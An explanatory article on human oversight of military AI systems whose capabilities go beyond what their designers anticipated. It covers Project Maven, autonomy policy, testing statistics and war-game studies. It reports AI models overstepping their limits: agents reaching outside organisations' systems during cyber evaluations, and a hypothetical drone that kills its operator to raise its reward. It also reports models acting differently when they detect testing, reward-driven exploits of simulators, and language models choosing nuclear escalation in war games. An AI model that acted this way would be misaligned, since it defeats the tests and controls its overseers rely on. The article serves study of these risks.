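# Human oversight of military AI systems that develop unanticipated capabilities

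## What military AI systems do and who is supposed to control them

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for tasks that once needed a person's eyes or judgment, such as finding a vehicle in hours of video, ranking targets or firing at an incoming missile. Much of it uses machine learning, in which engineers train a program on many examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and learn what it does largely by testing it. An armed force approves such a system based on a description of what the system is for, how it performed in tests, and where and against what targets it may be used. Human oversight means keeping the system and its users within that description, and noticing when the description is wrong. The United States has the fullest public record on the subject.

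### The main kinds of system

Perception software turns sensor data into labels. Project Maven, the best-known American AI programme, began with this kind of software. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to help analysts who had far more drone video than they could watch. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the narrow first task of supplying software to detect and classify objects in footage from the campaign against Islamic State. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, the team started with 38 classes of object and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, told a conference that AI would not be selecting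 targets in combat "any time soon".

A decision-support system proposes targets, plans or priorities to a person who formally decides. Maven has since become one. In Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes the present system as "essentially an overlay" that combines sensor data, satellite imagery and intelligence on enemy troops. It can generate options for striking a detected threat. By April 2026 users could also question it in ordinary language through Anthropic's model Claude, though that arrangement was about to end. Claude is a general-purpose model, trained for many tasks, placed inside a specialised system configured for military work.

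More than 100,000 people now use the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began in February 2026. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of that pace came from the software. The Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to discuss its performance in the war.

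An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The long-standing examples are defensive, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun aboard ships. The crew can set it to fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would often react too late.

Agents, a newer kind of system, pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and information sources along the way. The US example is Agent Network, announced in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025).

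Cyber tools search software for weaknesses to repair or exploit. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016 against six other machines. Although this was a contest rather than a military operation, it showed early on that machines could do such work without a person operating them.

The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers only part of this range. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, so video-sorting software and staff agents fall outside it unless they are counted as part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and determines when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The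 directive's wording gives this argument some support, because the functions it lists for a semi-autonomous weapon include cueing potential targets to an operator and ranking selected ones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions to replacing them. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, gave the department 90 days to revise the directive. That deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may have changed since.

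### Loops, judgment and control

Discussions of these weapons usually focus on where a person fits in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. The directive does not use the term, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches it to the directive's categories.

With a human in the loop, a person selects each target or specific group of targets, and the weapon engages only those. This includes missiles that steer themselves after launch. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of one model do not. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under the directive, that person must be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, which is difficult when the weapon works in seconds. With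 a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated.

Officials do not always use the words this way. Bloomberg reporters read an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, and NDTV carried their account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the doctrine, "human in the loop" describes current systems, "in which a human initiates actions", while in future systems AI would initiate actions and people would monitor them. This distinction depends on who starts the action, whereas the directive's depends on who selects the target. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

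Even when used consistently, these terms describe who formally decides, but not how quickly that person must decide or how well they understand the system proposing the targets. A staff that approves strikes from a list compiled by software is in the loop under any of these definitions, whether it approves one target a week or one about every minute and a half, the average pace on the first day in Iran. That average is only a crude guide to the time spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners may have prepared many of the targets beforehand.

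Two standards are meant to cover what the loop terms leave out. The American standard, in Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service explains that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

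Campaigners for new international rules ask for "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but they generally mean that a person should understand what the weapon is likely to do in the circumstances and be able to intervene in time. According to the Bloomberg report, the American standard "stops far short" of that aim. Suppose a commander activates an autonomous weapon over a busy strait for six hours. Under the US standard, his decision about the place, the hours and the purpose, backed by good test results, may well count as enough human judgment. A campaigner would ask whether anybody could foresee what would sail through the strait in that time, and might conclude that the commander had handed the decision over to the weapon.

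Both standards work poorly when a system does something unexpected. The commander who activates the system can judge it only as he understands it at the time. The person with the power to intervene has to recognise that something is wrong, which is difficult if nobody has told her what the system might do.

### Four cases that people confuse

"The AI did something unexpected" can mean different things. For example, a navy might buy software to recognise ships in video from a patrol drone. The specification lists twenty types of vessel, and the software is allowed to move the drone to get a better view. In daylight trials off the home coast, it labels 95% of ships correctly.

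In its first winter, the system mistakes fishing boats for patrol boats in fog. This is a failure both in the ordinary sense and under the directive's glossary, where the term covers a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform as designed, even when an unanticipated battlefield situation is the cause. Anyone who compares the system's labels with the real ships will see that its accuracy has dropped.

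In spring the navy moves the drone to a crowded strait, and its accuracy score climbs above 95. The score rises because the software sends the drone low around each ship's stern, where the camera can read the name. No designer foresaw this. It works very well until one of those passes takes the drone into a neighbouring country's territorial waters. The system was performing its task competently, and the high accuracy score made the unforeseen behaviour harder to notice. An action that the designers did not foresee is an unanticipated behaviour, whether it helps or harms the mission.

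Then an analyst, out of curiosity, shows the software pictures of sister ships and finds that it can tell them apart, so it could track a single ship from port to port. This is an unanticipated capability because the navy neither specified nor tested it. Nothing has gone wrong, and the software may have had the ability since delivery, but nobody knows how often it picks the wrong ship.

The naval staff hears of the discovery and feeds the software's identifications into the target list of a coastal missile battery. The staff has given the unchanged program a new use, which is called repurposing. An error that used to mean an analyst had to look again could now lead the battery to sink a ferry.

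One case can lead to another, as the story suggests, but they call for different remedies. The first needs more testing in fog, the stern-hugging drone needs someone to review how the system gets its results, and the missile battery needs someone with the authority to refuse the connection. The directive makes some provision for all three. It defines failure, requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" (a phrase it leaves undefined), and treats a substantial change in an autonomous weapon's mission or target set as grounds for fresh approval. It has no separate term for an unused ability in an unaltered system.

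Maven is a real case of widening use, but part of the growth was planned. Work's memo foresaw extending the technology to "other defense intelligence mission areas" once the video work succeeded. Google let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees protested in 2018, and Palantir replaced it in 2024, so the name probably covers several generations of software. By September 2026 the system had also replaced "six, eight, ten" others that the military used to analyse data, according to the department's AI chief in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Anyone still relying on the 2017 account, which listed 38 classes of object, would have badly misjudged what the system was doing over Iran.

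### Who can stop what

Seven groups of people have some power over a military AI system. In roughly the order in which they meet it:

1. The designer can leave a function out or build in a limit, such as a weapon that breaks off or asks for instructions when it cannot finish an engagement within the set time and area.
2. The tester can report that the system has not met its standard, and so hold up a system that should not go forward.
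3. The approving official can refuse to let development begin or to let the finished system enter service.
4. The commander can decline to use the system, or restrict the places, hours and targets for which subordinates use it.
5. The operator can reject a proposed target or, where the controls allow it, halt an engagement and switch the system off.
6. The supplier can forbid certain uses by contract or withhold its product; Anthropic, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.
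7. The legislature can outlaw a use or refuse to pay for it, provided it hears of the use in time, and the US Congress has for that reason required notice of changes to Directive 3000.09 and of waivers under it.

The seven checks would give more protection if they were independent, but they all rely on the same description of the system. The designer writes most of it, the tester bases trials on it, and the approving official reads the results. Commanders and operators learn it in training, and the directive requires them to use a weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing and approval. A supplier writes its contract around the uses it can imagine, and legislators depend on what the department reports. If the description was never complete or is no longer true, all seven checks can make the same mistake at once.

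Operators have one advantage over the rest because they work with the system every day. But they see only its output on the tasks they give it, and they may have little time to study even that. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems in the Iran war largely performed as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. This account suggests that busy staff would have little attention to spare for unexpected behavior, though it is not evidence that the systems behaved in ways their developers didn't expect.

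The directive also requires a way to keep the description up to date. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must verify that somebody is monitoring for changes in its operational environment, data inputs and use. The imagined navy could have followed that rule fully. Until the analyst tried the pictures of sister ships, though, its monitors would have had nothing to report about the software's ability to follow a single hull, because neither the program nor its use had changed.

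## How a system comes to do what its designers did not expect

Nobody programmed the imagined navy's drone to fly low behind ships. Such behaviour can arise when training or tuning rewards a result but leaves the method open. It can also arise when many machines react to one another, when a general-purpose model has more abilities than the buyer asked for, or when an assigned role changes how such a model reasons. Experiments support some of these explanations, but the one about drone swarms rests mostly on argument.

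### Rewarding the result and leaving the method open

In reinforcement learning, engineers build a simulated world and write a rule that turns events in it into a score, called the reward, instead of telling a program how to do its task. The program tries an action, observes the new situation, sometimes receives a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high total reward become more likely. After many rounds it has a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The engineers wrote the world and the reward, but they have to watch the policy to find out what it does. The policy may use any method that the simulator allows and the reward does not penalize.

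The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020 applied this to air combat. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted to know whether a program could learn close-range dogfighting, and hired the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory to build the arena. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the laboratory's side. Eight teams, from a university institute to a large defence contractor, each trained a program to fly one aircraft against another in a simulator that ran faster than real time. The laboratory supplied practice opponents, the simplest of which flew straight and level, while the best had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself.

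In the August 2020 final, Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its program then won all five fights against a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, who flew with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick.

Heron's program won by attacking head-on. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, it turned straight towards its opponent at the start of a fight, fired its gun as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. American training rules normally keep pilots at least 500 feet apart and forbid them to face off directly. The rules prevent accidents and also reflect a danger in real combat, where a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried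 to evade the attack. In the fifth fight he survived the opening passes and prolonged the fight, but he never fired a shot.

Pilots know about the head-on gun attack, which is forbidden, and mostly avoid it, so the Center can't be quite right to call this game plan "unimaginable for human pilots". GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the losing teams, noted that the shot is difficult and untypical of fighter pilots, and that the AI had learned on its own. A program in a simulator can try the attack again after losing a fight, whereas a pilot who gets it wrong may die.

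It is much less clear whether the tactic would work in the air. DeMay and colleagues concede that the best programs had "perfect state information", an exact knowledge of the situation that no real pilot has. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) quotes Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the contest for DARPA, as saying that the AI could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that the organisers had not considered. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), he limited the claim of victory to "this limited environment". Heron's program may have won 5–0 by finding a good tactic, or by finding a flaw in the simulator that let a bad tactic succeed. DARPA's follow-on programme moved the work to a real aircraft, the X-62A. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce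 breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes the aircraft as a means of exploring new AI behaviours, with test flights for final validation.

Engineers can try to limit what a program might learn to do by writing more of their own knowledge into the reward. A program learns slowly from only a win or loss at the end of a fight, so they may add points along the way for moves that an expert considers good. DeMay and colleagues warn that this practice, called reward shaping, often encourages behaviour that is "unintended or not in the spirit of the game". For example, a program that earns points for keeping its nose pointed at the enemy might learn to follow it around and never shoot. Shaping also stops the program from finding better solutions than the expert's. The laboratory preferred to start its own programs on easy fights and make the fights gradually harder. That avoids misleading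 rewards but gives the program even more freedom in how it fights, so designers can expect some surprises with either approach.

The most famous story about a badly chosen military reward is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and "killed" its operator for withholding permission to fire. After news outlets reported it as an experiment, Hamilton said that he had misspoken, that the Air Force had never run such a simulation, and that he had been describing a thought experiment. The reasoning is sound enough, since an operator's refusal lowers the score if only destroyed sites earn points, but the story is not evidence of how any actual system has behaved.

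### Many machines reacting to one another

Engineers usually write rules for the individual drones in a swarm, and they may not work out in advance how the group will behave when every drone follows them. Suppose that twelve drones are searching a valley for a missile launcher. Each drone flies towards any neighbour that reports a sighting, and each accepts a weaker image as a sighting when a neighbour has just reported one. Both rules make sense, because launchers travel with other vehicles. Then one drone mistakes a farm tractor for a launcher. Two neighbours fly over, accept weaker images of the same tractor and report it too, and their reports draw in the rest. Within minutes, although every drone has followed its rules correctly, the swarm has twelve sightings of one tractor and none of the drones is searching the other end of the valley.

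An engineer who tested one drone alone would never see this, since the lowered standard applies only when another drone reports. Testing drones in pairs would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten drones make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, not counting groups of three.

Specialists call this emergent behaviour. It arises from interactions between the parts of a system and is hard to predict from the parts alone. Daniel Trusilo of the University of St. Gallen wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* in 2022 that such behaviour is likely in complex military AI and not always bad. He argues that individual drones in a swarm may become less predictable while the swarm becomes more reliable, partly because it is harder for an enemy to defend against. His example is the Hunter 2-S, a drone that its maker, Halcon, promotes as able to coordinate with other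 drones of the same type.

Trusilo offers no field data, so his argument remains only plausible. It also depends on whose point of view one takes. A commander may care only that the swarm finds the launcher, and can tolerate some odd flying by individual drones. The farmer on the tractor faces one particular drone, and the reliability of the other eleven does not help him. Trusilo says that evaluators must decide at which level they are judging the system. Researchers who assessed the ethical risks of four robotic systems in 2020, using a method backed by the Swiss defence procurement office, faced the question of how to account for emergent behaviour at all.

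Software agents running on a server can interact in much the same way. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that separate agents may each produce valid outputs that conflict when combined. One agent might route a fuel convoy over a bridge while another, working from the same intelligence, recommends destroying the bridge before nightfall. It is then difficult to say which agent went wrong. Mistakes also reach the picture that commanders see sooner when agents hand tasks to other agents.

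### A model that can do more than the job requires

The early Maven software could mislabel drone video, but it couldn't write computer code. A general-purpose model, by contrast, learns from an enormous and varied body of material, and as it gets better at reproducing that material, it picks up skills that no engineer listed. If a contractor builds such a model into a tool for answering questions about intelligence reports, the model brings all its other skills with it, even though the tool's specification mentions only question answering. What the model can do with those skills depends on the supplier's safeguards and on the surrounding software, which determines whether the model can run programs or reach a network.

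Cyber attack is the best-measured of these skills. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time. It failed on Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that includes industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the office network before reaching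 that equipment.

A few weeks later the AI Security Institute had a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The institute concluded that ability can jump notably without a new release. An armed force that approved the model by name in April might therefore have had a considerably stronger one in May, if the supplier had passed the update on.

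These networks were easy to attack. Nobody was defending them, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the institute had already given the model access and told it to attack. The institute claims only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, and says it cannot tell how the model would fare against a well-defended one. The tests also did not identify which part of the model's training gave it this ability.

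The result was not a complete surprise to the people who measured it, either. The institute has tracked cyber skills since 2023 and built the range to find them. Whether a capability is unanticipated depends on whose expectations are considered. A logistics staff that bought the same model to summarise fuel reports would not anticipate that it could break into a network. They might never notice this ability if the model had no network access and nobody asked it to attack a network.

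Laboratories have had trouble keeping such abilities within their own tests. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had reached outside organisations' systems during cyber evaluations.

### The same model in a different role

A language model continues the text it receives. If the text casts it as a head of state in a crisis, the continuation draws on what people have written about heads of state in crises and may contain a kind of reasoning that never appeared when the model was summarising reports.

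Researchers have studied this mainly through war games. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the study found several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. He also cites a 2024 comparison in which models playing out a US–China crisis were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. The models in those studies are now several generations old.

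Payne, of King's College London, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline. Occasionally, the simulation represented an accident by replacing a model's action with a more severe one, and told only that model.

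Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from minimal ones to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. In open-ended games it was cautious, seldom went beyond nuclear posturing, and lost all four of its games against the other two models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. In one of these games it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign just before the deadline that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned the campaign into all-out war.

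Payne suspects that the caution comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours those they like. Raters presumably like restraint. He proposes that this sets a high threshold for escalation and that a deadline can push the model past it, but he admits nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

The 95% figure should be read with caution, because the scenarios encouraged some of the aggression. They told some players that an opportunity might not come again, and they gave one leader a reputation for unpredictability. Claude cited the line about the opportunity as a reason to press its advantage. Accidents, which always escalated the conflict, occurred in 86% of the games, and two of the three all-out wars resulted from the accident rule rather than a model's choice. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne cannot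 fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the surrounding story. No people played the same game, so it is unknown whether officers with the same briefing and victory conditions would have been less aggressive.

The change in GPT-5.2 is harder to dismiss, even though there were few games, because the accident rule and the lack of human players applied both with and without a deadline. Payne notes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. But a planning staff might well ask one for options, and if they had tried the model only in unhurried exercises, they could misjudge the advice they would get with an hour left.

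### Does military AI disappoint more often than it surprises?

Many people who work with military AI would say that the usual problem is software that does less than its makers promised. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) supports this view well. It describes brittleness, a rapid loss of performance when a system meets conditions outside its training, including differences that a person would think irrelevant. A weapon might be trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe, and then perform badly in the tropics. Engineers can make this worse by repeatedly adjusting the weapon to suit the European trials. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect AI weapons to underperform in conflict without additional validation. On that evidence, militaries should worry more about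 poor performance in unfamiliar conditions than about unexpected capabilities.

That may be the right order of priorities for many systems. But the same training process can produce both problems, because a program that has adapted closely to its training world may exploit that world's peculiarities and fail when they disappear. Heron's dogfighter may be an example. It surprised people in the simulator, but if it relied on perfect information, it would have performed worse in real flight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also recognize both problems, counting unanticipated escalation among the risks and expecting poor performance to take unintuitive forms.

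Counting recorded cases would not easily show how common unexpected abilities are. An unused ability is harder to notice than poor accuracy, so the record probably understates their number. Still, the lack of recorded cases is not evidence that hidden abilities are common.

In another objection, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps in the abilities of language models come from how researchers score them. If a task has *n* steps, and a model completes each step with probability *p* independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability *p*ⁿ. On a 32-step task such as The Last Ones, a model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes about 3% of its attempts, and one that completes each step 97% of the time finishes about 38%. A modest improvement on single steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability to someone who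 plots only finished attacks.

The institute's results partly fit this pattern. Complete takeovers rose from none to 3 in 10 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview, while the average number of steps rose from 16 to 22. The real steps differ in difficulty and depend on one another, so the formula illustrates the effect but does not predict the figures. The sceptics are right that the word "emergence" can make steady progress sound mysterious.

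The jump is still real for the network's owner, because an intruder has control of the network after 32 steps but not after 22. The smoother measure also helps only those who track it. The institute could watch the average climb because it had built the range and run earlier models on it. The imagined navy had no such record of how well its software told sister ships apart. Even if that skill had improved gradually with each version, the analyst with the pictures would have seen it appear all at once.

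Scoring can hide ability too. The institute also estimates the length of cyber task, in hours of expert work, that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but the institute does not yet know whether they mark a faster trend or a one-off. It limits how much text a model may process on each task to keep the results comparable. Without the limit, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a length. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

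Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. The institute's figures partly support them, since GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. This is a fair objection to the idea that Anthropic had built something unique, but a weaker one to worrying about the ability, because a quiet launch also reflects who had access, what they wanted to do and how well their targets were defended. If two suppliers' models can do this, a buyer who wants only fuel summaries cannot avoid the ability simply by choosing the other supplier.

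## What testing before use can and cannot show

A buyer who can't avoid an unwanted ability by changing suppliers can still test for it, if someone thinks to. Tests can establish an upper bound on how often a system fails at something the testers chose to measure, in the conditions they chose to try. This evidence is useful, but getting it takes more trials than most people expect, and it doesn't extend to behaviour nobody measured. Test results are even harder to use for predicting how agents, which choose their own steps, will behave in service.

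### How a military test works

Testing begins with a requirement, which states what the system has to do. For example, a gun that defends an air base by shooting down small drones on its own might have to hit drones within two kilometres and never fire at a friendly helicopter. "Defend the base" would be useless as a requirement because nobody could check whether the gun met it.

Testers then choose their cases. They cannot try every combination of drone, height, speed, weather and background, so they group situations that the gun should treat alike and try a few from each group. They pay close attention to the edges of the groups, such as a drone at exactly two kilometres. They can also run fewer trials by assuming that most faults depend on only one or two conditions. Five conditions with four settings each make 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings.

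The testers also need a rule for telling right behaviour from wrong, which software engineers call an oracle. For the gun this is easy, because instruments on the range record what was in the air and what the gun shot at. It is much harder for software that drafts campaign plans, because experienced officers may disagree about whether a plan is good, and no instrument can show who is right.

Finally, the testers run the trials, and evaluators judge the results against the stated criteria. An official outside the test organisation usually decides whether to put the gun into service, based on the test results as well as cost, schedule and how badly the troops need it.

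### What US policy asks of a test

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires developmental and operational testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon it covers, however the department buys the weapon. In developmental testing, engineers check a weapon while they are building it. Operational testing shows how the weapon performs for its intended users in conditions close to those of war.

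Together with training and doctrine, the tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated in realistic surroundings, against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. They must also show that it finishes each engagement within the time and area the commander intends, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small.

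The 2012 version of the directive used "ensure" where the current one uses "provide sufficient confidence". Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this a softer requirement in *NOTEWORTHY*. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of trials can guarantee the result of the next one. Scharre notes that the current version's limit on geographic area is new, and he concludes that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography.

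The directive sets no numerical threshold for sufficient confidence. The standard depends on the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, and an under secretary must oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive requires rigorous testing of AI in weapons and makes the department's chief AI officer responsible for guidance on how to do it. However, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports, it does not cover specific testing protocols for AI.

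US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers cannot write a test case for something nobody has thought of, but they can let a system run freely, record everything and look through the recordings for anything strange. Another clause, however, requires tests to show that a weapon's AI is robust "according to design requirements", so testers must judge the system against its designers' own description. A system cannot fail such a test because of an ability that the requirements never mention.

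The directive accounts for unintended behaviour that testing misses. Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct any such behaviour discovered in later operations. All these requirements may soon change more often, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an annual review of the directive as well as the immediate update.

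### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose that testers fly a helicopter past the gun 300 times and it never fires. If the gun wrongly fires on a fraction *p* of passes, and the passes are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives, to a close approximation,

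*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot rule out 1%, and at that rate 5,000 missions would produce about 50 failures. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take more than four years at 20 trials a day.

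If the system takes one wrongful shot during testing, the testers need about 475 passes instead of 300 to support the same 1% claim.

Simulation can supply 30,000 trials overnight, but the bound then applies only to the simulated gun. DARPA's dogfight organisers could not rule out that the winning program had exploited a flaw in their simulator. Testers normally have to repeat some of the same cases with the real system and check that the results agree.

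The meaning of an accuracy score also depends on what counts as one trial. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes inspection software that classifies 95% of single images correctly. A large item can take 30 images, and the chance of at least one error among them is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. The imagined navy's ship-recognition software had the same 95% score, so on a patrol that met 30 ships, it would probably mislabel at least one. The 78.5% figure assumes that errors are independent. If most errors occur on a few foggy days, more patrols will be free of errors and the foggy ones will be much worse.

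The same assumption is a weak point in the 3/*n* rule. Suppose the testers flew their 300 passes at ten sites, 30 at each, and the gun's behaviour depends almost entirely on the site, perhaps because of what stands on the skyline. They have then learned little more than they would have from ten trials, and the bound for ten clean trials is about 26%.

### Where the bound stops applying

The rule covers only failures that somebody scored. The navy's testers compared the software's labels with the real ships, but nobody scored the drone's flight path. If the drone had flown low behind a ship's stern in all 300 trials and read the name correctly each time, the testers would have recorded 300 successes. More trials scored the same way would have made them more confident, but they still would not have learned about the low flying. Recordings help because an analyst who later thinks of a new question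 can check the old flights for the answer.

An ability that the software did not use during trials is harder to find in the recordings. They would not have shown that it could tell sister ships apart unless a trial had happened to require it.

The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the test. Stadelmann and colleagues explain that this limit matters especially for machine learning because developers usually measure accuracy on examples held back from the training data, then assume that the data in actual use will resemble them. Where training examples are sparse, the program still produces an answer, which may be badly wrong, and it may give no sign that the answer is unreliable.

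Untested conditions can greatly weaken the assurance that a good test result gives. Suppose that 90% of the gun's encounters with helicopters resemble the trials, where the bound is 1%, and 10% take place in conditions that nobody tried. The trials put no bound on the failure rate in those conditions, so they show only that the overall rate should be below 0.9% plus 10%, or 10.9%. Over 5,000 encounters, the ceiling rises from 50 failures to 545. The gun is very unlikely to fail every time in the new conditions, but that conclusion comes from engineering judgment, not from the 300 trials.

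An enemy who learns what triggers a fault can trigger it every time, even if the fault seemed tolerable because it appeared in only one out of a thousand random encounters. The average failure rate from trials is then a poor guide to how often the system will fail in combat. This is why the directive requires testing against adaptive adversaries, although the people who play the enemy in a trial can use only the tricks they think of.

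Some language models also behave differently when they detect signs of testing, so a model that shows no problems in tests may behave that way only in situations that resemble them.

### Why agents strain the usual methods

Unlike the gun, AI agents don't do the same kind of thing each time. The Department of Defense still promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network. Richard and colleagues asked whether existing test methods could fulfill promises of that kind.

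Richard and colleagues judge the methods by the standard of an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. For the gun, the claim might be that over this base it will wrongly fire on fewer than one helicopter pass in a thousand. The evidence might be 3,000 clean passes on a desert range. The argument has to explain why passes in the desert are a good guide to passes over the base. Without a sound argument, a precise claim and many test results don't show what will happen in service. Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weakest part of an assurance case for agents.

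They reviewed 26 documents on testing, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 distinct practices. They also held a dozen interviews, of 30 to 60 minutes each, with people from military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. For each practice, they asked what it assumes about the system being tested. They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and conclude that AI agents weaken all eight.

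| Group | What testers assume | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | An agent works out new actions as it goes, so similar requests can lead to very different steps |
| Specifiability | Testers know in advance what inputs the system will receive | An agent decides which databases and sensors to consult |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms stays as it was in the test | New tools and helper agents can join after approval |
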